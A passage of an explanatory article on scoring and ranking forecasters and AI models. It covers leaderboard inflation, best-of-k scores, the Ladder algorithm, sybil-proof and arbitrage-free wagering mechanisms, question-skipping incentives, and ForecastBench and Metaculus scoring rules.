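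Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals. Cohere raised this in November 2024, and the following month the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling across models. Singh and colleagues say they continued to see disparities.

They recommend publishing every score permanently, including those from private tests, and limiting each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. The table shows that a limit of three would reduce the inflation but not remove it. Publishing all the scores would let readers correct for the inflation. The organisers could also score the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice, which would remove this bias without limiting private testing.

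### One attempt or the best of several

An AI system can also make several attempts at the same task. Its one-attempt score is the share of tasks it solves on a single try. Its best-of-k score counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system with a 20% chance per try therefore solves a task 89% of the time in ten tries.

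The two scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The first system scores 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten, while the second scores 50% in both cases.

The best-of-ten score is useful to a buyer who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests or checking a mathematical proof by computer. She pays for up to ten attempts and keeps the one that works. On a medical question, she may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right. If she picks one at random, her chance of getting a correct answer is the one-attempt score. The best-of-ten score would overstate that chance, because it assumes she picks a correct answer whenever there is one among the ten, which only someone with the answer key could do.

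Rewarding the best of several attempts can also make each attempt worse. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to answer A and 40% to answer B. If only one attempt counts, its best strategy is to answer A. If the best of ten independent attempts counts, its best strategy is to answer A about half the time and B the other half. This gives it a 99.9% chance of including the right answer, but lowers the chance that any one attempt is right from 60% to about 50%. A published score should therefore state how many attempts the system made and how one of them was chosen.

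### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

In many machine-learning contests, participants can submit answers to the same hidden test repeatedly and use the score they see each time to learn about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who knows none of the answers submits 100 sets of random guesses. She reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. Each set is now slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new questions, she would still be right only half the time.

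Kaggle limits this damage by computing the public leaderboard from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another. It also restricts how often participants may submit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out to keep the public leaderboard itself accurate. Their algorithm uses error rates, so lower is better, and works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say five percentage points.
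2. When a submission arrives, the algorithm computes its error rate on the hidden data.
3. If this beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

In the example, a participant who starts at 50% would need more than 55% correct to see any change. A random set of answers has less than one chance in a thousand of exceeding 55%, so she will probably learn nothing from her 100 submissions that she can use in a vote.

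The proof bounds how much a participant can learn from her scores. With a step of five points, her displayed score can improve only about twenty times, however many entries she submits. Her feedback therefore consists only of when those improvements came and how large they were. The number of possible feedback histories is small enough that, with enough hidden data, the scores are probably accurate in all of them.

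Blum and Hardt prove that the largest error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They also prove that the error must grow somewhat under any method, even if the participant fixes all her entries in advance, because the best of many entries benefits from luck.

For a realistic contest with 10,000 hidden examples and 1,000 submissions, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed best score is within about 16 percentage points of its true value. The Ladder did much better in their experiments. A deliberate attack quickly made a Kaggle-style leaderboard inaccurate but produced only a small bias in the Ladder. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards were nearly the same. Blum and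 Hardt used a version that doesn't require choosing a step size and shows a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant.

Running a separate Ladder for each participant assumes that nobody has several accounts, since each new account would bring fresh feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone with ten accounts could force the organiser to collect ten times as much. Blum and Hardt instead suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard. Each new submission, whoever sent it, is compared with the entry in first place, then second, and so on until its rank is determined.

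## Paying forecasters who may hold several accounts or act together

Duplicate accounts cost money to an organiser who pays for forecasts. Suppose a scheme pays each account one dollar minus its Brier score. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely expects 84 cents from one honest account and $8.40 from ten. She has no reason to lie in any of them, but the organiser pays ten times for one belief. The duplicates also distort the combined forecast. If three other people report 50%, the average report is 57.5% when she has one account and about 73% when she has ten.

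Computer scientists call one person's duplicate accounts "sybils", and a scheme "sybil-proof" if nobody can earn more by splitting into several accounts. In *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) point out that a scheme encourages duplicates if nobody can lose money under it, since each new account is another free chance of payment.

The event lotteries described earlier have this problem too. Among 100 equally accurate contestants, each with one account, a contestant has a 1% chance of winning each lottery, and opening a second account raises that to almost 2%. Extra accounts can also help bidders when a seller allocates a good. Pan, Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2024) show in *On sybil-proof mechanisms* that, among schemes that always allocate the good, treat bidders alike and reward honest bids, the only sybil-proof one is the auction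 in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

### Subtracting the average score

Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a rule in 2004 that needs no outside money. Each forecaster receives her score minus everyone's average score, so the payments add up to zero and the worse forecasters pay the better ones. Forecasting platforms use similar relative scores to compare people. The rule is strictly proper for anyone with a single account, because her own score makes up only part of the average subtracted from it.

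But it still rewards duplicates. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 0.8 and has three rivals who expect 0.6 on average:

| Her accounts | Average score of all accounts | Expected payment per account | Her expected total | Average loss per rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.754 | 0.046 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Each new account raises the average and so lowers the payment per account, but her total keeps rising towards 0.6. Subtracting only the average of the other accounts doesn't help, because she would then expect 0.20 from one account and 0.30 from two.

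### Making forecasters put up a stake

A second account pays under this rule because it doubles the forecaster's stake at no cost to her. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, therefore ask each participant to deposit a wager along with her report. Their scheme, called weighted-score wagering, returns the wager plus or minus

her wager × (her score − the average score of all participants, weighted by their wagers).

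In the example, if everyone wagers $1, she expects to gain 15 cents. If she splits her dollar between two accounts, the weighted average is still 0.65, so she expects 7.5 cents from each account, which gives the same total. To get the 24 cents that two accounts earned her before, she has to wager $2, which she can do just as well from one account.

Accounts with the same report have the same score, and they affect the weighted average only through the sum of their wagers, so splitting a wager among them changes nobody's payment. A forecaster can't gain by giving her accounts different reports either. If she has wagered a share f of all the money, her total payment is (1 − f) times the sum of her accounts' scores, each multiplied by its wager, minus an amount she can't influence. Since the rule is strictly proper, she does best by reporting her belief from every account. If she believes 80%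 and splits her dollar between reports of 60% and 100%, she expects to lose 3 cents compared with reporting 80% from both accounts.

The scheme modifies racetrack betting, in which the people who bet on the winner share all the money. Racetrack betting can reward people for betting against their beliefs. Suppose there is $90 on "yes" and $10 on "no", and someone with a dollar to bet thinks "yes" has a 60% chance. She expects to lose 33 cents by betting on "yes" and to gain $2.67 by betting on "no", because so few people would share the pot with her. Lambert and colleagues multiply every gain and loss by the share of the money that was on the winning side. With this change, she expects to gain 2 cents by betting on "yes" and to lose 18 cents by betting on "no". The full scheme lets people report probabilities and uses the Brier score in place of winning or losing.

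### Why this scheme is nearly the only one

The 2014 paper by Lambert and colleagues considers schemes that share out all the wagers, never take more than a participant has wagered, and respond smoothly to changes in the reports. It asks for five properties:

1. Payments don't depend on who the participants are.
2. A participant's expected share of the money rises as her report gets closer to the true probability.
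3. Her expected share falls as a rival's report gets closer to the true probability.
4. If several participants give the same report, everyone else's payments depend only on the total those participants have wagered.
5. Multiplying all the wagers by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

Weighted-score wagering with the Brier score has all five properties, and the only other schemes that do are versions of it with every gain and loss scaled down by the same factor. To prove this, Lambert and colleagues first show that the second and third properties imply that each payment is a sum of separate terms, one for each person's report. The Brier score is the only smooth score whose expected value always falls as the report moves away from the true probability in either direction, so each term must be quadratic. The fourth property extends the result from equal to unequal wagers, since the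 scheme must treat a $3 wager like three $1 wagers with the same report. If the second and third properties apply only when someone moves her report all the way to the true probability, other smooth proper scores also qualify.

Under these axioms, the scheme gives forecasters weak incentives. If a forecaster reports 80% and three rivals report 60%, all with $1 wagers, she gains 9 cents if the event happens and loses 21 cents if it doesn't. No forecaster can win more than she wagers, whereas a racetrack bettor can win many times her stake on a long shot.

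It also assumes fixed beliefs. If participants would learn from each other's bets, the total amount wagered can be a clue to the outcome, and a participant's best report differs slightly from their belief. In an example with three participants, one who believes the probability is 50% does best to report 49.4%. Lambert and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as each person's share of the money becomes small.

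Since the payments add up to zero, some forecasters can gain only if others lose. People who bet for fun may accept that, but paid experts won't. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the organiser join as a participant, with her own forecast and a wager that serves as the subsidy. A forecaster then expects to take money from the organiser only if his forecast is more accurate than hers, and he still can't increase his share by splitting his wager across accounts.

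### A sure profit from other people's disagreement

Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a participant who knows nothing about the event can make a sure profit from weighted-score wagering when the others disagree. Suppose two rivals report 20% and 80%, and everyone wagers $1. One rival will score 0.96 and the other 0.36, so their average is 0.66. A third participant who reports 50% scores 0.75 and gains 6 cents whether or not the event happens. Any report between 41.7% and 58.3% guarantees her a profit.

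This is consistent with properness. If she believed 80%, she would expect 12 cents from saying so, though she would lose money if the event didn't happen. She can't calculate the safe range without knowing her rivals' reports, and all participants report simultaneously. But she may be able to guess those reports, for instance if she knows that the rivals use two well-known models. She is then paid without having added any information about the event.

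The profit exists because the Brier penalty is a squared error. The penalty for the average of several reports is smaller than the average of their penalties, and the difference is the variance of the reports, here 0.09. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each participant with the others' combined forecast instead of their average score. With the Brier score, the combined forecast can be the wager-weighted average of the others' reports. These are the gains and losses in cents under both schemes:

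| Report | Original, event happens | Original, it doesn't | Repaired, event happens | Repaired, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −33 | +27 | −34.5 | +25.5 |
| 50% | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +27 | −33 | +25.5 | −34.5 |
| Organiser | 0 | 0 | +9 | +9 |

The organiser now keeps the profit from disagreement. Anyone acting alone still does best by reporting honestly, and Chen and colleagues prove that splitting a wager among several accounts still never raises the expected payment.

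The repair gives up the property that a participant expects to earn less whenever a rival's report moves closer to her own belief. Suppose three people report 10%, 40% and 70%. The participant at 40% matches the average of the other two and gains nothing. If the person at 10% switches to 40%, the average of the others becomes 55%, and the participant who believes 40% now expects to gain 1.5 cents. Chen and colleagues show that any scheme that keeps this property also allows sure profits, provided that payments vary continuously with the reports and nobody loses money when everyone agrees.

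### Replacing payments with lotteries

*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) raises the stakes by making payouts random. In its simplest scheme, one participant wins the entire pot, and each participant's chance of winning is proportional to what weighted-score wagering would have paid her. The participant who reported 50% in the table would have received $1.06 of the $3 pot under weighted-score wagering, so here she has a 35.3% chance of winning $3 and otherwise loses her dollar.

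She can now lose, so the scheme formally has no arbitrage. But randomness alone doesn't remove the reward for exploiting disagreement. Her expected profit is still 6 cents, and she could collect it fairly reliably by repeating the trick on many questions.

In another version, the organiser reverses the outcome with a known probability before scoring each participant, and adjusts the scores so that their average equals the participant's ordinary score. Suppose the event happens, a participant reported 80%, and the chance of reversal is 20%. She scores 1.16 if the outcome is left as it is, which has an 80% chance, and 0.16 if it is reversed. Her average is 0.96, which is her ordinary Brier score. The same adjustment works when the organiser has only an unreliable record of the outcome but knows how often it is wrong.

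### Forecasters who agree on their reports

Two participants can also collude against the repaired wagering scheme. In the table, the participants who report 20% and 80% lose a combined 9 cents whatever happens. If both report 50% instead, all the reports match and nobody loses anything, so the pair saves 9 cents.

The same trick works when the organiser pays each forecaster an ordinary Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give an example in which three forecasters believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. They can report honestly or all report the average, 60%:

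| Forecaster's belief | Honest, rain | Honest, dry | All report 60%, rain | All report 60%, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Total | 2.38 | 1.78 | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The group gains 0.14 in either case. This is arbitrage because the change raises the group's total in at least one outcome and lowers it in none. The forecaster at 90% earns less than before if it rains, but the others can compensate her. If they agree in advance that each will receive what she would have earned by reporting honestly, plus a third of the gain, all three are better off whether or not it rains.

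Colluders don't need to trust each other. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary, such as a website, that collects honest forecasts, submits their average under every name, and pays each forecaster what her honest report would have earned. The forecasters have no reason to lie to the website, and the website keeps the remaining 0.14.

An organiser who only wants the plain average of the reports loses little, because she still gets 60%. But she can't see that the forecasters disagreed, give more weight to the one she trusts most, or find out over time who is accurate. She also can't be sure that 60% is the average of their beliefs, since any shared report from about 54.6% to 63.7% would also have guaranteed the group a profit.

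### Why every strictly proper rule allows it

Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper rule with a smooth curve has this weakness on a yes-or-no question. The proof uses the convex curve from the first section. A report's two possible payments are the heights of its tangent at the left and right edges.

1. Draw the tangents for the honest reports of everyone in the group, and take the average of these lines. Its heights at the two edges are the group's average payments.
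2. Each tangent touches the curve at only one point and lies below it everywhere else. If the forecasters disagree, their tangents touch at different points, so the average line lies strictly below the whole curve.
3. Slide the average line straight up until it touches the curve. It is now the tangent for some report q, which lies between the lowest and highest beliefs.
4. If everyone reports q, each forecaster's payments are the heights of this higher line. The line has risen by the same amount at both edges, so the group gains equally in both outcomes.

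Under the Brier score, q is the average belief, and the group's total gain is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and q. Two people who believe 20% and 80% therefore gain nine times as much as two who believe 40% and 60%. Under the log score, the forecasters should average the logarithms of their odds. The three forecasters in the example would all report 64.5% and gain about 0.40 points in total.

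Relative payments don't solve the problem. Chun and Shachter show that under the Kilgour-Gerchak rule or weighted-score wagering, any group of two or more can still gain as long as its members disagree and it doesn't include everyone. Raising the group's scores also raises the average that the organiser subtracts, but by less. Under the Kilgour-Gerchak rule, the three forecasters' sure gain of 0.14 falls to 0.035 if they have one rival, but only to 0.136 if they have 97. Weighted-score wagering is proof only against groups whose members all hold the same belief, although the 2008 paper by Lambert and colleagues describes it as proof against groups.

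### A contract that rules out sure gains

With only two forecasters, the organiser can pay each one her own score minus the other's. The payments always add up to zero, so the two can't increase their combined payment by acting together. With three or more forecasters, a smaller group can still gain at the expense of the others even if all the payments add up to zero.

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper scheme could prevent arbitrage by groups of every size. Freeman and others found one in 2020 that works if nobody may report a probability very close to 0% or 100%, but the payments it needs grow exponentially as the permitted range widens. Neyman and Roughgarden then found a scheme that allows every report. With m forecasters and a yes-or-no question, each receives

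her Brier score − (m − 1)² × the Brier score of the others' average report + a × the probability which that average gave to what happened.

The constant a must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)². Neyman and Roughgarden use a Brier score with twice the spread and a constant α = 2a, and their general condition for n possible outcomes is α < 0 or α ≥ 2(m − 1)²n. A forecaster's own report affects only the first term, so the scheme is strictly proper.

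To see what the factor (m − 1)² does, write e for the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that didn't happen, and T for the sum of these errors over all m forecasters. Her own Brier penalty is e². The others' average error is (T − e)/(m − 1), and multiplying its square by (m − 1)² gives (T − e)². Apart from a constant, the first two terms of her payment are therefore

(T − e)² − e² = T² − 2Te.

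The squares of e cancel, so a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' errors and on the outsiders' reports. The group gains nothing by moving everyone to its average, because that leaves the sum unchanged. In the example, the first two terms add up to −7.56 if it rains and −5.76 if it stays dry, whether the members report honestly or all three report 60%.

A group can still change its average report, but for the permitted values of a, the term with a ensures that any such change lowers the group's total in one of the two outcomes. Setting a to zero also works unless all but two forecasters give an outcome a probability of zero, so an organiser who forbids reports of exactly 0% and 100% can leave the term out.

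### What the contract costs

The first drawback is that a forecaster's payment depends mostly on other people. With ten forecasters and *a* just below zero, her payment can vary by about 82 points, and her own report controls only one of those points. Suppose the organiser adds a fixed fee and scales the payments to run from $0 to $100. A forecaster who misreports her belief by ten percentage points then expects to lose 1.2 cents, compared with $1 under the Brier score on the same scale. She also earns more when the others do badly, which gives her a reason to mislead them.

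A second drawback is that the contract prevents only sure gains. Neyman and Roughgarden define expected arbitrage as a joint change of reports that raises the group's expected total in at least one member's opinion and lowers it in no member's opinion. Their contract allows this whenever there are more than two forecasters. Suppose three forecasters all believe 50%. If they all report 100%, each one's own expected score falls by 0.25. The expected score of the others' average also falls by 0.25, but the contract multiplies that change by −4, which turns it into a gain of 1. Each forecaster therefore expects a net gain of 0.75.

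Someone with two accounts can do this alone. Suppose she believes the probability is 70% and holds two of the three accounts, while the third reports 50%. When a is just below zero, she expects about 0.56 more from reporting 0% from both accounts than from reporting 70% from both. When a is 8 or more, she does best by reporting 100% from both. The contract prevents sure gains by groups but, unlike weighted-score wagering, gives a person with duplicate accounts a reason to lie.

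### Does random pairing prevent expected gains?

Neyman and Roughgarden asked whether any strictly proper scheme is free of expected arbitrage. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) gives two randomised schemes that are. In the first, the organiser collects the reports, then pairs the forecasters at random and pays each one her Brier score minus her partner's. Two colluders who are paired together can't gain, because their payments cancel.

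The proof considers only colluders who are partners, and the claim fails for the others. Suppose that two of four forecasters collude, and that they believe 40% and 60%. If they report honestly, their scores add up to 0.64 + 0.84 = 1.48 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, the sum is 1.50. These are their results after the draw:

| Draw | Probability | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
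|---|---|---|---|
| The colluders are partners | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Each has an outsider as partner | 2/3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The two forecasters never lose by colluding and gain two times out of three. With 100 forecasters, two colluders have only a one in 99 chance of being drawn as partners, so the draw hardly deters them.

Edwards's second scheme arranges the forecasters in a random ring and pays each her score minus that of the person before her. A market scoring rule makes a similar comparison between successive reports. The proof assumes that colluders sit next to one another, but the random order can separate them. The two colluders in the example again gain 0.013 on average, whatever the outcome.

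Both schemes fail because groups can exploit them. Averaged over the draw, each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others. This is the Kilgour-Gerchak rule up to a constant factor, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that the rule has this weakness.

Subtracting a different multiple of the rivals' scores doesn't work either. Suppose each forecaster receives her own Brier score minus k times the sum of everyone else's. In a group of c people, the organiser adds each member's score once and subtracts it k(c − 1) times, so the group's total contains its members' scores multiplied by

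1 − k(c − 1).

If this number is positive, members who disagree gain by all reporting their average. If it is negative, they can gain by deliberately forecasting badly. It is zero for only one group size. With three forecasters, k = 1 prevents any pair from gaining by colluding, but all three together can profit from bad forecasts. Setting k = 1/2 prevents all three from gaining together, but any pair can profit from averaging. A scheme that prevents expected arbitrage among three or more forecasters would have to do more than subtract a fixed multiple of the rivals' scores.

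## Letting forecasters choose their questions

Subtracting rivals' scores doesn't prevent collusion, but it helps with forecasters who skip questions. Suppose a forecaster knows that one event has a 2% chance and another has a 50% chance. She expects a Brier score of 0.98 on the first and 0.75 on the second. If the organiser ranks people by their average score, she does best to answer only the first question, because answering both lowers her expected average to 0.87. She answers that question honestly, but the organiser doesn't learn her forecast for the second event.

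Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions such a forecaster should avoid. If her average so far is 0.90, answering a question with a probability between about 11% and 89% will on average lower it, even if she knows that probability exactly. A report between 32% and 68% lowers her average whatever happens. For example, a report of 40% can score at most 0.84.

### Making everyone answer

The simplest remedy is to make every question compulsory. ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models predict real events, started this way, with a standard set of 1,000 questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Entrants now get 500 questions every two weeks and have one day to answer them (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

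People seldom answer every question, although a program can answer 500 in a day. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues describe a tournament that encouraged its 1,593 participants to forecast as many of its 199 questions as possible. They wanted to analyze people who had forecast nearly all of the 133 questions that had two possible answers, and they used 241 participants.

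When questions are compulsory, the organiser also decides which kind of skill is rewarded most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions. The usual frequency of "yes" is 50% for half of them and 5% for the other half. A forecaster who always reports the usual frequency gets an average score of 0.851. Predicting every question in the 5% group perfectly would raise that to only 0.875. The forecaster could gain about as much by learning to sort the 50% group into events with a 28% chance and events with a 72% chance.

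### Filling the gaps

When a forecaster skips a question, the organiser can instead enter a forecast for her. If this forecast is always 50%, skipping is the same as reporting 50%, so under a proper score she never gains by skipping. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) says that ForecastBench uses this rule and lists only models that have answered at least 95% of their questions.

If a blank is instead filled with the crowd's forecast, a forecaster does best to skip any question on which she expects the crowd to outscore her. Suppose she knows nothing about a question and expects to score 0.75 by reporting 50%, but thinks the crowd will score 0.85. She should leave it blank and receive the crowd's score. Her total then no longer measures her own skill, though an organiser who only wants informed forecasts may not mind.

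People who compare forecasting models after the event often find that some forecasts are missing too. *Handling missing forecasts*, a software guide, suggests either filling in the missing scores or comparing models only on the questions they all answered. If forecasters know in advance that the second method will be used, any of them can remove a question from the comparison by skipping it. Suppose one forecaster expects scores of 0.9 and 0.6 on two questions, and her rival expects 0.8 on both. By skipping the second question, she can expect to win by 0.9 to 0.8 instead of losing by an average of 0.75 to 0.8.

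### Scoring against the other forecasters

A relative score subtracts a benchmark computed from other forecasters' reports on the same question. Metaculus' version, the Peer score, is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, with the difference multiplied by 100, according to its *Scores FAQ*. In the example of the 2% and 50% events, a forecaster whose rivals know as much as she does expects a relative score of zero on both, so she no longer gains by choosing the easy question.

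Subtracting the others' scores keeps a proper rule proper. Let B(x) be the others' average score when the outcome is x. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0) − [p·B(1) + (1 − p)·B(0)].

Her report r doesn't appear in the square brackets, so the report that maximises the first part also maximises the whole. The same proof works for any benchmark she can't influence, such as the score of a market price. The proof fails if the others see her report and change theirs in response.

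Relative scores don't remove the incentive to skip questions if the organiser averages them. Suppose a forecaster expects relative scores of 10, 6 and 1 on three questions:

| Questions she answers | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.67 | 17 |
| The first two | 8 | 16 |
| Only the first | 10 | 10 |

A forecaster scored on her average gains from answering a question only if she expects to do better on it than her average so far. If she is scored on the sum, she gains whenever she expects to beat the benchmark. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows for certain that it won't happen. Her Brier score is only 0.0025 better than the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen note that good forecasters' average leads are many times larger, so under an average she would keep this knowledge to herself.

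The sum has the opposite bias, since it rewards people for answering many questions. Someone who gains 1 point on each of 100 questions finishes ahead of someone who gains 10 on each of nine. The sum therefore measures how much a forecaster contributed more than how good she is. She may still skip a question if she expects to do worse on it than other forecasters, unless she can see their forecasts and copy them.

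Relative scores also give a forecaster a reason to worsen the scores she is compared with. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens extra accounts and enters poor forecasts on the questions she has answered. Suppose she believes an event has an 80% chance and reports this, while five rivals report 60%. She expects to beat their average Brier score by 0.04. If she adds five accounts that report 0%, her expected lead rises to 0.34. This works best on questions that few other people have answered. In this example, using the median instead of the average would prevent the gain, because the median report would still be 60%.

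### Adjusting for difficulty

A relative score also depends on who else answered the question, and it can't compare two forecasters who answered in different years against different rivals. ForecastBench faced this problem as new AI models replaced old ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that they replaced the plain Brier score with one that adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula, with the Brier score as a penalty:

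adjusted penalty = penalty − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. For these, the difficulty is the penalty that the market's own forecast would have received, so the adjusted score is a relative score with the market as its benchmark. The other questions come from databases, and for them a statistical model estimates the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. A small example with Brier rewards shows the idea:

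| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.80 | not answered | 0.875 |
| Model B | not answered | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

Model A has the higher average, but model B beat it by 0.05 on the only question they both answered. The method uses this 0.05 as the difference in skill, so it ranks B first. By this estimate, question 3 was hard and A would have scored 0.65 on it.

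The comparison in this example depends entirely on one shared question, and some real comparisons have none. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, so the benchmark compares them only through other models that shared questions with each. This matters because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected in April that such comparisons are extrapolations. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters, which would allow a direct comparison.

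The institute's simulations support the adjustment. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But Dominus also found that the adjustment isn't neutral. In 423,396 forecasts on market questions, the average entrant's penalty was only about 0.067 higher when the market's was 0.1 higher. An entrant who could choose would therefore pick questions on which the market's penalty is high. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their result by only 0.0006, while their lead over the market was 0.0173.

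The adjustment preserves the incentive for honesty on market questions, because an entrant can't change the market's forecast. On database questions, her own scores slightly affect the estimated difficulty, so the proof holds only approximately.

In March 2026 ForecastBench began publishing its results as a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average adjusted penalty). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that this was an error after a reader questioned it. Without the adjustment, the index for a single question is the linear score from the first section, which rewards exaggeration. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over many questions. If a forecaster believes that each of 100 independent events has a 65% chance of happening, she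 maximizes her expected index by reporting about 65.15% for each.

### What the platforms do now

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament contestants by the sum of their Peer scores. Contestants get zero for questions they don't answer and for the time before their first forecast on a question. If a question resolves early, they also get zero for the time left until its scheduled closing date, which avoids the timing flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open.

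Each contestant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her sum. Metaculus says that this encourages people to answer every question, and that the method is "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. But squaring also rewards variability, which gives contestants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a contestant thinks an event is 70% likely, everyone else reports 60%, and the rest of the prize pool is fixed. Her best report is 71% if she expects 1,000 points from her other questions, and 72% if she expects 500.

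Metaculus also has an accuracy leaderboard based on the average Peer score. When Metaculus first tried a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It therefore decided that anyone with fewer than 40 questions would get a score of zero for each missing question.

Up to 40 questions, this works like a sum, because the total is always divided by 40. Beyond 40, the incentive to skip questions returns. Suppose a forecaster has averaged 20 points over 40 questions. She joins another question halfway through and is 20 points better than the others from then on. Her score for the whole period is 10, so her average falls to 19.8 although she forecast as well as before. Metaculus acknowledges the problem and has considered letting forecasters declare, before their first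 forecast on a question, whether it will count. That would remove the reason to skip questions, but the ranking would still reward people for choosing their questions well.

*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula for the "Accuracy Score" that Good Judgment Open's software used. Each day, the software compared a forecaster's Brier score with the median score of everyone who had a forecast on the question. It added up the differences, counting days without a forecast as zero, and divided by the number of days the question was open. The median included her own score, so the proof above doesn't quite apply, but on a yes-or-no question she still couldn't improve her expected result for a given day by lying. The score still had the timing flaw, because the software divided by the actual number of days.

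Schuler and colleagues object that the score penalizes early mistakes too harshly. If two people wrongly give an event a 25% chance, the one who answered a day earlier gets the larger penalty, although she had less information. This may be an unfair way to measure skill, but the incentive requires it because each day works like a separate question. Schuler and colleagues propose treating every missing day as the largest possible error. A forecaster would then always score better by answering, even if she knew nothing and reported 50%.

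| Ranking | What a missing forecast counts as | When skipping a question pays |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournaments | Zero Peer score | When she expects to do clearly worse than the others |
| Metaculus accuracy leaderboard | Zero up to 40 questions, then nothing | After 40 questions, when she expects less than her average |
| Good Judgment Open's Accuracy Score, if added up over questions | Zero for each missing day | When she expects to do worse than the median |
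| ForecastBench | A forecast of 50% | Practically never |

### What the choice of questions reveals

A forecaster's choice of questions can be evidence of her skill. Psychologists who design school tests have long used item response models to compare students who answered different questions. In the simplest model, a student's chance of a correct answer depends on her ability minus the question's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Merkle and colleagues adapted these models to probability forecasts. Their model treats a forecast, after a mathematical transformation, as the sum of how easy the question was at the time, the forecaster's ability multiplied by how well the question separates good forecasters from bad ones, and random error.

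The model assumes that answers are missing at random, which Merkle and colleagues thought unlikely for the tournament as a whole. Partly for this reason, they used only forecasters who had answered nearly every question, though they warned that these people surely differed from the other forecasters.

A later paper by the same researchers, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017), built the choice of questions into the model. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and that using this information improved the estimates of their ability. This may be because practice makes people better, or because people who are doing well are keener to continue.

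It also means that skipping a question is evidence about a forecaster's ability. An organiser who has to guess how someone would have scored on the questions she skipped may do better to assume a below-average score than an average one. Merkle and colleagues suggest that a model of this kind could encourage participation. But once forecasters know that answering more questions raises their estimated ability, bad forecasters can answer more too, which makes the number of answers a less reliable sign of ability.

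### Choosing when to predict

A forecaster may also be free to choose when to predict, which can make her accurate without any knowledge. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, imagines a frog who wants to cross a road and can wait as long as she likes. If at most one car will ever come, she can cross in a randomly chosen minute of the first 100, and her chance of being hit is at most 1%. Drucker also proves that if cars pass in no more than 10% of minutes in the long run, the frog can cross safely with a probability as close to 90% as she likes, however the cars are spaced.

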